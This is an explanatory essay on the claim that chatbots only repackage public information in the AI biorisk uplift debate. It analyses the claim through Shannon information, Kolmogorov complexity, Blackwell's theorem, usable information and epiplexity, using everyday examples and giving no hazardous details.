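# New Information and Repackaged Information in Claims about AI Uplift

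## What does it mean to say that a chatbot only repackages information?

The claim that a chatbot only repackages information comes from a debate over whether chatbots make it easier to cause harm with a pathogen or a toxin. Biologists, companies and governments have disagreed about this since about 2023. Some sceptics argue that chatbots do not make it easier, because they can tell users only what other people have already published.

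Sceptics who speak of repackaging are referring to chatbots rather than biological design tools. A chatbot is a language model that people converse with, and a language model is a program that developers train on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. The training text ranges from ordinary web pages to scientific papers, and a chatbot on its own has no laboratory in which to check or extend what those papers report. Scientists train many biological design tools on DNA sequences or protein structures instead, and some of these tools can propose molecules that no text describes.

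### Uplift and the baseline

Whether a chatbot adds anything depends on what a person would have had without it. Evaluators call this the baseline, and they usually assume it includes the internet and a search engine. Uplift is how much more likely a person is to complete a task, or how much better they do it, with the AI system than with the baseline alone. Suppose 20 in 100 home bakers produce a decent sourdough loaf with a search engine, and 30 in 100 do when they also have a chatbot. The uplift is ten percentage points. The chatbot also raised the chance of success by half, but that figure leaves out the starting point. This matters when the starting point is very low, because doubling a chance of one in a thousand raises it only to two in a thousand.

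The baseline is narrower than the public sources, which are all the published texts and data that anyone may lawfully read, even if they are hard to find. For example, a Finnish dissertation on sourdough in a small university's online catalogue is a public source, but it is little help to a baker who can't read Finnish and whose searches never turn it up.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all test their models for uplift in biology, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a reason for doing so in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He argued that few people have both the training and the desire to carry out a biological attack. A program that supplied the skill would put such attacks within reach of people who have only the desire, in a field where the possible damage is very large and defence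 is difficult. Past attacks are a poor guide to how much difference such a program would make. Stephanie Batalis, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told Transformer that there have been too few to show whether a lack of knowledge is what holds people back. Specialists in computer security, by contrast, can study many successful and failed attacks. Developers therefore have to estimate biological uplift by experiment and by questioning the models.

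### The argument in its plain form

People who say that a chatbot only repackages information argue that, because developers train chatbots on existing text, anything true and useful in a chatbot's answer was already in public sources, where a person with a search engine could have read it. They conclude that the chatbot changes the wording, length or order of the material but adds nothing to what the person could learn or do.

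*AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (The New York Times, 2026) reports the sceptics' argument that chatbots present information already on the internet. Developers that measure uplift in their own tests use the same reasoning when asked about particular conversations. When reporters showed Google worrying exchanges with an earlier version of Gemini, a spokesperson replied that the company's biologists had found the information publicly available and not harmful. An OpenAI spokesperson said that, judging by public reports, the suspect in a criminal case in India had sought information already accessible online.

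Sceptics often add a second argument, that making a dangerous virus takes years of hands-on experience, so published text can do little for someone who has never worked in a laboratory. This argument is separate from the first, which is about what people have published, and a person can accept either without the other.

### The dispute since 2023

*How to solve AI biosecurity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a spring 2023 briefing in which Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, told White House officials how a chatbot could help someone prepare a biological attack. According to Amodei, sceptics that year said that all the necessary information was on Google and that language models added nothing. He doesn't name them, but Transformer describes the early scepticism in much the same terms.

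Other doubts in 2023 were more about practical difficulties than about what had already been published. Semafor's *AI assisted bioterrorism is top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*, from that November, described the danger as still hypothetical. It quoted Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who objected that people imagine new technologies advancing in a straight line and forget the difficulties their users face.

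Batalis made a more careful version of the public-availability point in *AI and Biorisk*, a CSET explainer based on the tools of autumn 2023. She concluded that neither novices nor experts need AI to find the foundational information. She noted that beginners can already learn the underlying biology from advanced high-school courses, an international student competition with more than 75,000 past participants, training programmes for factory technicians, and free videos and online courses. Trained scientists have the research literature, which describes methods in detail so that others can repeat the work. She judged that the barrier to scientific information is not high even for beginners, but added that success also depends on laboratory experience, which not all of these routes provide.

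Batalis thought a chatbot might still make the search easier or faster for a novice, though she expected it to help an expert much less. Without one, she wrote, a novice has to find material, choose between sources and combine the pieces into a plan, all while learning the vocabulary. A chatbot can explain concepts, set out steps and put technical writing into plain language. She called it unclear whether this gave any advantage over an internet search, and how large, partly because nobody checks a chatbot's answers for accuracy. She also raised the possibility that, whatever the answers contained, people who had assumed such weapons were out of reach might try because they believed a chatbot lowered the barrier.

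In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) reviewed the studies available by late 2024 and judged them to be at an early stage, often speculative, or limited in method and openness. They concluded that, on the available evidence, the language models of that time posed no immediate risk, and they asked for more rigorous studies of future models. Their scepticism rested on the state of the evidence and would have to change if the evidence did, whereas the repackaging argument, if it is correct, applies to any model that learns from published text.

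RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* took the opposite side, arguing that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge, the know-how people gain by practice and do not usually write down. It cited the historical case of a Norwegian extremist who managed complex chemistry, as well as dialogues with three 2024 models that, in RAND's judgement, gave accurate instructions. Such dialogues are evidence of the quality of the text, but only indirectly of what a reader could do with it.

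By January 2026, Amodei regarded the Google argument as already refuted. He wrote that it was "never true" that a search engine could supply everything necessary. Some of the data was free to download, but certain key steps and a great deal of practical know-how were not. By the end of 2023, he wrote, language models were clearly going beyond Google for some parts of the process. In his account, sceptics then argued that chatbots offered theory and could not help with the whole task. He answered with Anthropic's own measurements from mid-2025, which led the company to release its newer models under stricter safeguards.

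Amodei's reply deserves some caution because he runs a company that sells the product in question and gives the sceptics' view in his own words. For obvious reasons, he also does not list the missing steps, so an outsider cannot check the claim from the essay. The sceptics' second argument is that a chatbot cannot help much because some know-how is unwritten, but Amodei uses that same point to explain why Google was never enough.

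A language model trained on published text might still supply something that Google could not, and there are several possible explanations. The text may be public but hard to find with ordinary searches. Every piece may be public, but nobody may have put them together. Or the whole thing may be public in a form that the person asking cannot use. Amodei does not choose between these explanations, though his main worry is help that responds to the user. He compares it to technical support, where someone talks a caller through a fault and stays on the line when the first fix fails.

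Opinions still varied widely in the autumn of 2026. In September Anthropic published a report on misuse of its models that included five biological cases, in which users had concealed their countries while asking for help with pathogens or toxins. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who had reviewed the report before publication, called its findings "chilling" in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Marc Eloit, a virologist retired from the Institut Pasteur, was less alarmed. Wain-Hobson's *Anthropic Park 2* quotes him as saying he saw nothing in the five cases that people could not have done without AI. Eloit added that AI does put such protocols "within reach of a wider audience", which increases the risk of misuse. Wain-Hobson, a critic of risky virology, noticed that in the reactions the journal *Science* had collected,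 people from security and public health tended to see danger, while academics tended to play it down.

Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford University, judged in the same month that chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude had so far changed the risk only modestly. The Greek news site Enikos relayed his view from a New York Times analysis, which described models trained directly on DNA as a greater cause for concern. Thomas Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, said in the same analysis that a chatbot can offer a malicious user much more than a web search does, because the user can ask follow-up questions and get help when something goes wrong. The two views may be compatible, since a chatbot can be far more useful than a search engine and still leave the overall risk about the same if other obstacles remain.

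Few of these people hold the more extreme positions on either side. War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, from October 2026, describes one camp that expects a superhuman AI to invent a civilisation-ending virus and another that expects AI to add nothing beyond what the best human experts can do. Its author, a bioengineering researcher, rejects both. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* also rejects both. It dismisses the picture of a harmless chatbot that merely summarises journal articles, and says the danger comes from scientific work becoming easier, faster and cheaper.

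### Three senses of "new"

Eloit's two remarks are consistent because the first is about whether anyone could have done the work without AI and the second is about how many people could. The word "new" can cause the same kind of confusion because it has at least three senses in this debate.

- An answer is new in the information-theoretic sense if it reduces uncertainty about the world further than all the sources taken together could.
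- An answer is new in the epistemic sense if it states something true and justified that no one knew or, on a weaker reading, that no single source stated.
- An answer is new in the practical sense if it enables a particular person to do something that they could not do, or could do only at much greater cost, with the baseline.

Suppose a washing machine stops halfway through a cycle and shows an error code. A page in the printed manual, which is in German, explains that the code means a blocked drain filter and describes how to clear it. The owner reads only English, and her baseline is the manual and a pocket dictionary. She photographs the page, a chatbot translates it, and she has the machine running ten minutes later.

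The translation contains nothing new in the information-theoretic sense, because someone who had understood the German page would be no less uncertain about the machine after reading the English one. It is also not new in the epistemic sense, on either reading, because the manufacturer knew the remedy and the manual states it in full. Practical novelty always depends on the person and the baseline. The translation is new in this sense to the owner, who would otherwise have spent an evening with the dictionary or paid for a repair, but not to her German-speaking neighbour. If the owner's baseline had included a free translation website, the chatbot would have given her little or nothing new.

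An answer can also fail in all three senses even if it matches no source. If the chatbot describes a reset button that the machine does not have, the sentence is original but false and unhelpful.

People tend to lump translation, synthesis, summary and reordering together as repackaging. Translation puts content into another language, or specialist vocabulary into everyday words. Synthesis combines several sources into a statement or procedure that none of them contains whole. For example, if the manual gives descaling intervals for soft and hard water, and the local water company publishes the hardness of the supply in each district, an owner can combine them to find the interval for a machine at a particular address. Summary keeps only part of a text, such as the four lines about the drain filter in a sixty-page manual. Reordering keeps the content and changes the sequence. A manual that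 explains how to open the filter and only afterwards says to drain the water first is complete and correct, but an owner who follows it line by line will flood the kitchen. A chatbot that answers "why has my machine stopped?" may perform all four operations in one paragraph, which makes it hard to tell afterwards which of them helped.

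## Can combining or rewriting sources add information in Shannon's sense?

A program that only translates, summarises, reorders or combines texts cannot add information in Shannon's sense. This is a theorem of information theory, which the engineer Claude Shannon founded in 1948, and it supports part of what the sceptics claim. Shannon measured information by how much a message reduces uncertainty. He left out what messages mean because a communication system has to work for any message someone might send.

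### Measuring uncertainty with a coin

The surprisal of an event, measured in bits, is the base-two logarithm of one divided by the event's probability. A fair coin lands heads with probability 1/2, so heads has a surprisal of log₂ 2, or 1 bit. If a bent coin lands heads nine times in ten, heads has a surprisal of about 0.15 bits, and tails, which is rarer, has about 3.3 bits.

The entropy of an uncertain quantity W, written H(W), is the average surprisal of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Entropy is 1 bit for the fair coin and about 0.47 bits for the bent one, which is easier to predict because it usually lands heads.

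Mutual information is the amount by which a source S reduces the entropy of W on average:

I(S;W) = H(W) − H(W given S)

Suppose a fair coin lands behind a screen, and Ben glimpses it and reports the right side nine times in ten. Before his report, a listener has 1 bit of uncertainty. Afterwards, the listener is 90% confident in one side, which leaves 0.47 bits, the same as for the bent coin, so the report carries about 0.53 bits. This figure is an average over possible reports. Grünwald and Vitányi, in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, point out that a particular message can leave someone less certain than before, as when a person who was almost sure that a shop was open finds an ambiguous notice on its door.

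The figure of 0.53 bits also limits how much the report can improve a forecast. Suppose a forecaster states probabilities and is scored by the surprisal of whatever happens, where lower is better. *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (Catt, 2026) starts from the established result that the mutual information is the largest average reduction in this score that any forecasting method can get from a source. A better method may come closer to a reduction of 0.53 bits but can't exceed it.

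### The data processing inequality

Let W now be whatever part of the world a question is about, S all the sources taken together, and A the answer that a program produces from them. The three form a chain, W → S → A, if the sources are the program's only contact with W. The data processing inequality then holds:

I(A;W) ≤ I(S;W)

Suppose Carla cannot see the coin but repeats Ben's report, getting it wrong one time in ten. Her version is right when both of them are right or both are wrong, which happens 82% of the time, so it carries about 0.32 bits of information about the coin. If she repeated him perfectly, or translated him faithfully into Portuguese, her version would carry the same 0.53 bits as his. She cannot get above 0.53 bits by rewording his report unless she also looks at the coin.

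As Grünwald and Vitányi explain, this is because mutual information depends only on probabilities, not on how the messages are worded. A faithful translation renames each message and leaves every probability unchanged. A summary merges messages, since several originals may shorten to the same few lines, and merging cannot increase mutual information. The program's random choices add no information either, because they are independent of W.

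The proof takes two lines. What S and A jointly reveal about W equals what one of them reveals plus what the other then adds, and it does not matter which comes first:

I(S;W) + I(A;W given S) = I(A;W) + I(S;W given A)

The second term on the left is zero, because A depends on W only through S. The second term on the right is the information the answer left out, which can't be negative. So I(S;W) is at least as large as I(A;W).

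Sometimes an answer leaves out nothing that matters. If someone tosses a bent coin a hundred times to find out how bent it is, the total number of heads is as useful as the full list of results. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (Paxton, 2026) defines it as one that captures all the information in the data about the quantity of interest. Catt notes that the two sides of the inequality are equal only for summaries of this kind. The total would be of little use to someone who suspected the coin became more bent during the tossing, since they would need to know the order of the results.

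### The same law for individual texts

Shannon's quantities depend on which messages a source might have sent and how probable each one was. Those probabilities are hard to specify for a library. Grünwald and Vitányi quote the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, who thought that Shannon's definition suited a stream of congratulatory telegrams but did not see how to apply it to a novel or its translation. In the 1960s, Kolmogorov, Ray Solomonoff and Gregory Chaitin independently developed a measure of the information in individual texts.

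The Kolmogorov complexity of a text x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints x and then stops. A very short program can print a million zeros. A record of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly has no pattern, so any program that prints it has to contain the whole record. Changing the programming language changes these lengths by at most a fixed amount, whatever the text.

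Two texts share information if one program can print both in fewer bits than two separate programs would need:

I(x:y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y)

A novel and its translation would share a great deal. If a program q turns text x into text z, a law parallel to the data processing inequality holds, up to a small constant:

I(z:y) ≤ I(x:y) + K(q)

So processing x can increase its information about y by no more than the length of the program that does the processing. Leonid Levin was the first to prove a result of this kind. Levin (2026), in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, first published in 1984, compares such processing to interrogating a witness who knows nothing about the crime. A program that makes random choices might gain information by luck, but Grünwald and Vitányi show that the chance of gaining d bits is at most about 2 to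 the power of minus d, or roughly one in a million for 20 bits.

The term K(q) matters for language models because a model is a very large file of numbers. If x is only the page that a user pastes into a chatbot, q is the whole model, and the answer may contain much about the world that the page does not. But the model's numbers came from training, so if x also includes all the training text, q is only the training procedure, which is short by comparison. The law therefore puts a useful limit on a chatbot only if the sources include everything its developers trained it on.

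### What the sceptic can claim

The sceptic is right that a system limited to processing texts cannot learn more about the world than all those texts jointly contain. This applies to any such system, however capable, and equally to a scholar who works only from texts.

The limit is less restrictive when the texts contain more information, but nobody can calculate that amount exactly. Grünwald and Vitányi note that no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every text. They also note that neither theory distinguishes meaningful from meaningless information, so a list of random serial numbers may contain more bits than repair instructions. Public sources on a thoroughly studied and described subject may leave very little uncertainty, so an answer could be very informative without exceeding the limit.

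The chain breaks if the answer depends on the world by some route other than the sources. This happens when a system runs its own baking trials or takes readings from a thermometer in the oven. It also happens when a user writes that the dough has not risen after three hours, since no library records the state of that dough. Thomas Inglesby's observation that a chatbot's users can ask for help when something goes wrong describes a conversation of this kind. The inequality still holds once the new measurement M counts as a source:

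I(A;W) ≤ I(S and M;W)

According to Catt, extra inputs improve a forecast only as far as they raise the mutual information. A measurement can raise it, but another copy of a text the forecaster already has cannot. Training may also add information from outside the public sources. If developers pay specialists to write or grade answers, some of the specialists' unpublished knowledge can end up in the model.

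### Sources that are informative only together

The inequality limits an answer to what its sources contain jointly, not to what any single source contains. For example, suppose a staircase has a light switch at each end, and the light is on when exactly one switch is up, a relation called exclusive-or. Each switch is equally likely to be up or down, independently of the other.

| Bottom switch (X) | Top switch (Y) | Light (W) |
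|---|---|---|
| down | down | off |
| down | up | on |
| up | down | on |
| up | up | off |

One person keeps a log of the bottom switch, and another keeps a log of the top one. If a reader learns from the first log that the bottom switch was up, two rows of the table are still possible, one with the light on and one with it off, so that log gives her 0 bits about the light. The second log alone also gives 0 bits, but the two together show whether the light was on, which is 1 bit.

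If a program reads both logs and writes "the light was on", its answer carries 1 bit about the light, while each log alone carries none. The inequality still holds because the two logs together also carry 1 bit. An inspector who checked the logs separately would find nothing about the light in either, but would be wrong to conclude that someone with both could learn nothing about it.

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, call information of this kind synergy. Their method, partial information decomposition, divides what two sources jointly reveal into four parts:

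I(X and Y;W) = unique to X + unique to Y + redundant + synergistic

Unique information is available from only one source. Redundant information is available from either source, as when both people log whether the light itself is on. Synergistic information is available only from the two sources combined. The information X provides alone is the sum of its unique part and the redundant part. For the staircase light, that sum is zero, and neither part can be negative, so both are zero. The same is true of Y, so the whole bit of information about the light is synergistic.

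Most pairs of sources are less extreme. Williams and Beer consider a case with three equally likely outcomes, such as a cake being in a red, a blue or a green tin. One note states whether the cake is in the red tin, and another whether it is in the blue one. Together they remove all the uncertainty, about 1.58 bits. By Williams and Beer's measure, each note supplies a third of a bit that the other lacks, and about 0.58 bits are redundant because either note narrows the choice. The remaining third of a bit is synergy, because a reader needs both notes to be sure of finding out whether the cake is in the green tin.

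Researchers disagree about how to calculate these parts in general. For each possible outcome, Williams and Beer find the smallest amount of information that any source provides about it, then average those amounts to get the redundancy. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) argues that this does not fully capture redundancy. Suppose W is the result of two independent fair coin flips and each source reports a different flip. Each source then provides 1 bit about every outcome, so the measure counts 1 bit as redundant even though the reports have nothing in common. *Redundancy and synergy in dual decompositions of mutual information gain* (2016) still described some parts of the framework as more widely accepted than others. This dispute does not affect the result for the staircase light, which follows from the two zeros.

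### Information depends on what the reader already has

So far the comparison has been between an answer and all the sources. A reader usually has only some of them. If R is what the reader already has, the information that an answer adds for that reader is the further drop in uncertainty:

I(A;W given R) = H(W given R) − H(W given R and A)

Suppose a chatbot gives three readers the same word-for-word copy of Ben's report. How much each gains depends on what they have already heard. The first has heard nothing about the coin and gains 0.53 bits. The second has heard only Carla's unreliable version, so they already have 0.32 bits and gain the remaining 0.21. The third heard Ben directly and gains nothing.

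The effect is larger with the staircase light. The answer "the light was on" gives a full bit to a reader who has only the downstairs log. The upstairs log also gives that reader a full bit about the light, but it would give none to someone without the downstairs log. So nobody can tell from a text alone how much it will add for a reader.

The reader's gain here is also limited to what the sources contain about W beyond what the reader already has. In general, the gain is certain to be zero only if R already contains everything that S does about W. Catt applies the same reasoning to forecasters who use only recent observations. They lose exactly the information that the older observations would add to the recent ones. A shopkeeper who predicts December's sales from November's may gain a lot from last December's figure, even if it was published long ago.

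A user can therefore learn something from an answer whose contents were already public, unless they already had the relevant sources. A sceptic can reply that anyone with a search engine has access to all of those sources, so R should include everything a search could reach. No theorem can settle this disagreement, because it is about what people actually find and read.

### When a copy is never worth more than the original

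Bits measure how much uncertainty a source removes, but a person may care only about making a particular decision well. The statistician David Blackwell addressed this in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) with a theorem about degraded copies. A degraded copy of a source is anything that someone could produce from it by deleting, merging or randomly altering what it contains. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) states the theorem this way: one source is at least as good as another for every possible decision, whatever the stakes and the decision maker's prior beliefs, if and only if the other is a degraded copy of it.

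Half of the proof is simple. Someone with the original can make the copy herself and follow any strategy that uses it, so she can always do at least as well as someone with only the copy. In a bet on the hidden coin, a listener who follows Ben wins 90% of the time and one who follows Carla wins 82%. Hearing Carla as well as Ben does not raise the 90%, and no change in the prizes would make Carla's version more useful than Ben's. It is much harder to prove the converse, that if one source is never worse than another for any decision, the second could be produced from the first. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, extended the result to experiments with infinitely many possible outcomes.

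When neither source is a degraded copy of the other, the one that provides more bits may be less useful for making a decision. Rauh and colleagues give a numerical example that can be illustrated with a washing machine that has two warning lamps. The machine has a blocked filter with probability 3/8, a broken pump with probability 1/4, and no fault with probability 3/8. The owner must either clean the filter or replace the pump. She scores one point for the right repair and zero if the machine had no fault.

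The red lamp always lights for a broken pump and lights a third of the time otherwise. The yellow lamp also always lights for a broken pump, but it lights two-thirds of the time for a blocked filter and never when the machine is sound. The yellow lamp carries about 0.66 bits about the state of the machine, and the red one only about 0.31. Yet an owner who makes the best use of her lamp scores half a point on average with the red one and only three-eighths of a point with the yellow. Much of the yellow lamp's extra information is about whether the machine is sound, and her choice doesn't affect her score when it is.

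A chatbot's summary of a manual is a degraded copy in Blackwell's sense if the chatbot used nothing else. An ideal decision maker would never do better with the summary than with the manual. But the simple half of the proof assumes that producing the summary herself and working out the best use of the manual would take her no time or effort. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, point out that Shannon's and Kolmogorov's theories similarly assume that the observer has unlimited computing power.

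## Why can a rewritten text tell a reader more than its sources did?

A rewritten text can tell a reader more than its sources did because readers cannot work out everything the sources imply. If anyone with a search engine already has every public source, as a sceptic might argue, then in Shannon's theory an answer that a program produces from those sources alone adds 0 bits. The answer may still tell a great deal to a person or program with limited time, skill and computing power.

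### What the number 8051 leaves to the reader

The number 8051 is the product of two primes, 83 and 97. No other pair of primes gives the same product, so in Shannon's sense, naming the factors to someone who knows the number adds 0 bits. Yet few people who see 8051 could name them. A reader who tries the primes in order, starting with 2, makes 22 unsuccessful divisions before reaching 83. Once told the factors, the reader can confirm them with a single multiplication.

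How much work the friend saves depends on the reader. A reader who notices that 8051 is 90² − 7² can rewrite it as (90 − 7) × (90 + 7) and factor it in seconds, and one who can already use a factoring website hardly needs the friend.

With much larger numbers, neither the trick nor the website would help. A computer can multiply two random 300-digit primes in a tiny fraction of a second, but no published method lets existing computers recover the primes from the product in a practical time. RSA encryption relies on this. The product still determines the primes, so a page that prints all three numbers carries no more Shannon information than one that prints only the product. But only someone with the primes can read messages encrypted with that product.

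### The work that a message saves

In 1988 the physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure of the computation behind a text, which he called logical depth. Finzi and colleagues describe it as the number of steps that a program of nearly the shortest possible length takes to produce the text. A million zeros and a record of a million coin tosses are both shallow, because the shortest program for each only has to repeat a zero or copy out the tosses. A table of the moon's position each day for a century is deeper. A short program can calculate it from the laws of motion and a starting position, but this takes many more steps than copying.

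Bennett used a table of this kind to explain what makes a message valuable. The table contains no more information than the equations and starting positions behind it, but it saves its owner from redoing the calculation. For him, a message's value is the work its sender has plausibly done that its receiver need not repeat. The coin record has far more bits than the table's short program, but it is worth little by this standard.

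Logical depth doesn't depend on who reads a text, so it only partly explains how the factors of 8051 can help a reader. The answer "83 and 97" is too short to be deep, because a program can simply print it. It saves work only for someone who starts with 8051 and doesn't know its factors.

### Information that a particular reader can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, included the reader in their definition of information. They begin with a set V of prediction rules that the reader is able to apply. Each rule takes a source, or nothing at all, and returns probabilities for the answer to a question W. The score is the surprisal of the true answer, so lower is better. H_V(W) is the average score of the best rule in V when the reader has no source, and H_V(W given S) is the average score of the best rule when the reader has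 source S. Predictive V-information is the difference:

I_V(S → W) = H_V(W) − H_V(W given S)

If V contains every possible rule, this is Shannon's mutual information. A narrower set can give other familiar measures. For example, if the reader can only fit straight lines, the measure is proportional to R², the share of variation that a regression explains.

The staircase light shows how processing can increase this quantity. The light is on when exactly one of its two switches is up. Suppose a caretaker has a log for each switch but only has time to open one before saying whether the light was on. Her set V contains rules that use either log, but none that uses both, and either log alone leaves the odds even. If a program has read both logs and recorded in a one-line note whether the light was on, she can open the note instead and answer correctly.

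| What the caretaker has | Shannon information about the light | Information she can use |
|---|---|---|
| Both logs | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| The one-line note | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Xu and colleagues make the same point with encryption. With unlimited computing power, anyone could turn an RSA-encrypted message into plain text or the reverse, so both versions carry the same Shannon information about any question. People and language-processing programs can predict almost nothing from the encrypted version, so decrypting it raises the usable information from nearly zero.

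This does not contradict the data processing inequality, which concerns readers who can apply any rule whatever. Such a reader could write the one-line note herself, so receiving it would not help her. The caretaker would have to read both logs to write it, and she doesn't have time. Shannon's figure also remains an upper limit. Xu and colleagues show that removing rules from V can never reduce a reader's remaining uncertainty. It follows that if the reader can state the correct odds before seeing any source, then:

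I_V(A → W) ≤ I(A;W) ≤ I(S;W)

So an answer can bring a limited reader closer to what the sources jointly contain, but no further.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a version of the measure that fits readers who already have the sources. It counts only the information someone can use beyond what another variable already gives them. For the caretaker, who has both logs, the note adds 1 usable bit, even though the corresponding Shannon quantity is zero.

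These figures are averages. Usable information cannot be negative on average, because V must always include the option of ignoring a source. In a particular case, however, the reader may do worse by using the source, as when a summary that usually helps misleads someone whose case is unusual. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses a version of the measure for single cases, which is negative when a model would have predicted better without the input.

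Finzi and colleagues criticize V-information for limiting how long a reader may take to apply a rule but not how long the reader may take to find a good one, so the best rule in V might be one that no reader would find in practice. They also wanted to measure how much a learner gains from data rather than how much uncertainty remains.

### Three apparent paradoxes

Finzi and colleagues try to explain why some training data is more valuable than other data. Developers increasingly train language models on text generated by other models. Classical theory suggests that such text contains no information beyond what was in the generating model and its original data, yet training on it can improve a model. Finzi and colleagues identify three classical results that seem to conflict with experience.

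AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, started with rules that fit into a few hundred bytes and ended up with a neural network of tens of millions of numbers, playing better than any human. Yet classical theory implies that computation cannot create information.

The theory also implies that two texts contain the same total information in either order, but language models learn English better from left to right than in reverse.

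Finally, the theory seems to imply that a program trained to imitate a process can at best reproduce that process. Finzi and colleagues quote a counterexample from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever. To predict the name a detective reveals at the end of a novel, a program has to infer the murderer from the clues, whereas the novelist may have chosen the murderer first and written clues to fit.

Finzi and colleagues attribute all three conflicts to the assumption that observers have unlimited computing power. Without that assumption, a short description of AlphaZero is not equivalent to the result of running it for thousands of hours.

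### Epiplexity

Their alternative measure is epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity. It separates the patterns that a limited observer can learn from the part of the data that the observer can't predict. Given some data and a limit on running time, consider every program that can assign probabilities to the data within that limit. The best program is the one that makes this total as small as possible:

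length of the program in bits + average surprisal of the data under the program

The length of the best program is the data's epiplexity, and the surprisal that remains is the data's time-bounded entropy. Suppose the data are a million tosses of a bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten. The time-bounded entropy is about 470,000 bits, because no program can do much better than assigning heads a 90% probability on each toss. The epiplexity is tiny, because a program that assigns this probability is very short.

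Computation can produce a lot of apparent randomness without producing structure. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long sequence that no fast program can tell from coin tosses. The sequence contains no more Shannon information than the seed. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for observers limited to fast programs, the sequence's time-bounded entropy nearly equals its length, while its epiplexity stays close to constant. The proof assumes that such generators exist, as most of modern cryptography does.

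Nobody can search through every program, so the researchers estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. Their simpler method uses the curve of a network's surprisal during training. For each piece of training data, they subtract the surprisal under the finished network from the surprisal when the network first processes it. The sum of these differences is the area between the curve and its final level. This area is small for random data, because the curve never falls, and for trivial data, because it falls almost at once. It is large when the network keeps improving for a long time.

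This method rests partly on a heuristic. In a more rigorous method, the researchers train a "student" network on data that a "teacher" network generates, and count the bits needed to convey those data to someone who already has the student. This takes two to ten times as long. The simpler method typically gives estimates several times larger, but the two sets of estimates correlate well, particularly among similar datasets. Finzi and colleagues therefore recommend the simpler method for rough rankings. Both methods consider only certain kinds of neural network, so the results are approximations.

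### Working out consequences in advance

Finzi and colleagues used elementary cellular automata to test whether computation could also create structure. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each set to 0 or 1, and a rule that produces the next row. The rule sets each cell's new value based on its old value and those of its two neighbours, so there are 256 possible rules. The researchers applied a rule 48 times to rows of 64 cells and trained networks to predict the last row from the first. They estimated the information in 100 million symbols of output for each of three rules.

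Rule 15 produces regular patterns, which the networks quickly learned to predict, so its output had little epiplexity and little time-bounded entropy. With rule 30 the networks made no progress, and the output had the maximum time-bounded entropy but no epiplexity. With rule 54 they kept improving with more computing power, and the output had high epiplexity and some randomness. In all three cases, the first row and the rule determine the last row.

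A text that states what follows from its sources resembles the last row. Some summaries do this by reporting a result, such as the average of ten thousand oven temperatures, rather than only deleting lines. The experiment shows that working out consequences does not always produce something worth learning. A derived text may state the obvious, as with rule 15, or be incomprehensible to its readers, as with rule 30. Finzi and colleagues suggest avoiding easily reversed transformations when generating training data, because these create little that a learner could not already have found.

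The amount of structure also depends on the learner's computing power. In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues applied rule 54 for 64 steps. Some networks predicted the last row directly, while others first wrote out intermediate rows. With limited computing power, the direct networks did better and had to learn more and more patterns. Above a certain level, networks that wrote out 16 stages suddenly did better, and the estimated epiplexity fell sharply. The researchers think these networks had probably learned to apply the short rule repeatedly. Networks that wrote out only two, four or eight stages had no advantage over the direct ones. A step-by-step explanation may also fail to help if its steps are too large for the reader or if the reader has no time to follow them.

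### Leaving something out

A summary leaves things out, and Finzi and colleagues tested what happens when neural networks have to fill in the gaps. They applied rule 30 for only four steps to rows of 32 cells, then hid up to five cells of the first row from the networks. To predict the last row, a network had to consider what the hidden cells might have been. The computing power needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, and the estimated epiplexity also grew.

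They found a similar effect with sequences of 512 symbols drawn from an alphabet of eight. A table gave the probability that each symbol would follow each of the others. Networks that received the whole table only had to look up the probabilities, and networks that received none of it had to estimate them from the sequence. Networks that received part of the table had to learn to do both, and epiplexity was highest for them.

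So a learner may learn more structure from an incomplete text than from the full one, even though the incomplete text contains less information in the classical sense. But this finding is about training. Someone who needs to bake a loaf tonight would rather have the whole recipe than practice working out the missing quantities.

Choosing which documents to train on is another way of leaving things out. Finzi and colleagues re-examined an experiment in which other researchers trained models with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) on 125 billion tokens (short pieces of text). An algorithm that favoured material from which the model was improving fastest led to higher average performance on seven tasks, and higher estimated epiplexity, than ordinary sampling did. This fits the theory, but comparing two sampling methods cannot show that the extra epiplexity caused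 the improvement.

### Changing the order

Reordering a text cannot change its total Shannon information, but it can change how much of the text a reader with limited computing power can predict. Finzi and colleagues give the example of two primes and their product. A reader who can multiply can predict the product exactly if the primes come first. But if a large enough product comes first, the primes that follow look almost random.

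They prove a general version for one-way permutations. Such a permutation scrambles n-bit strings so that no two strings have the same scrambled form. A fast program can scramble any string, but no fast program can unscramble more than a negligible fraction of them. Nobody has proved that such permutations exist. If they do, a reader limited to fast programs faces more total uncertainty when the scrambled string comes first than when the original does, and for long enough strings the difference is larger than any fixed multiple of log n.

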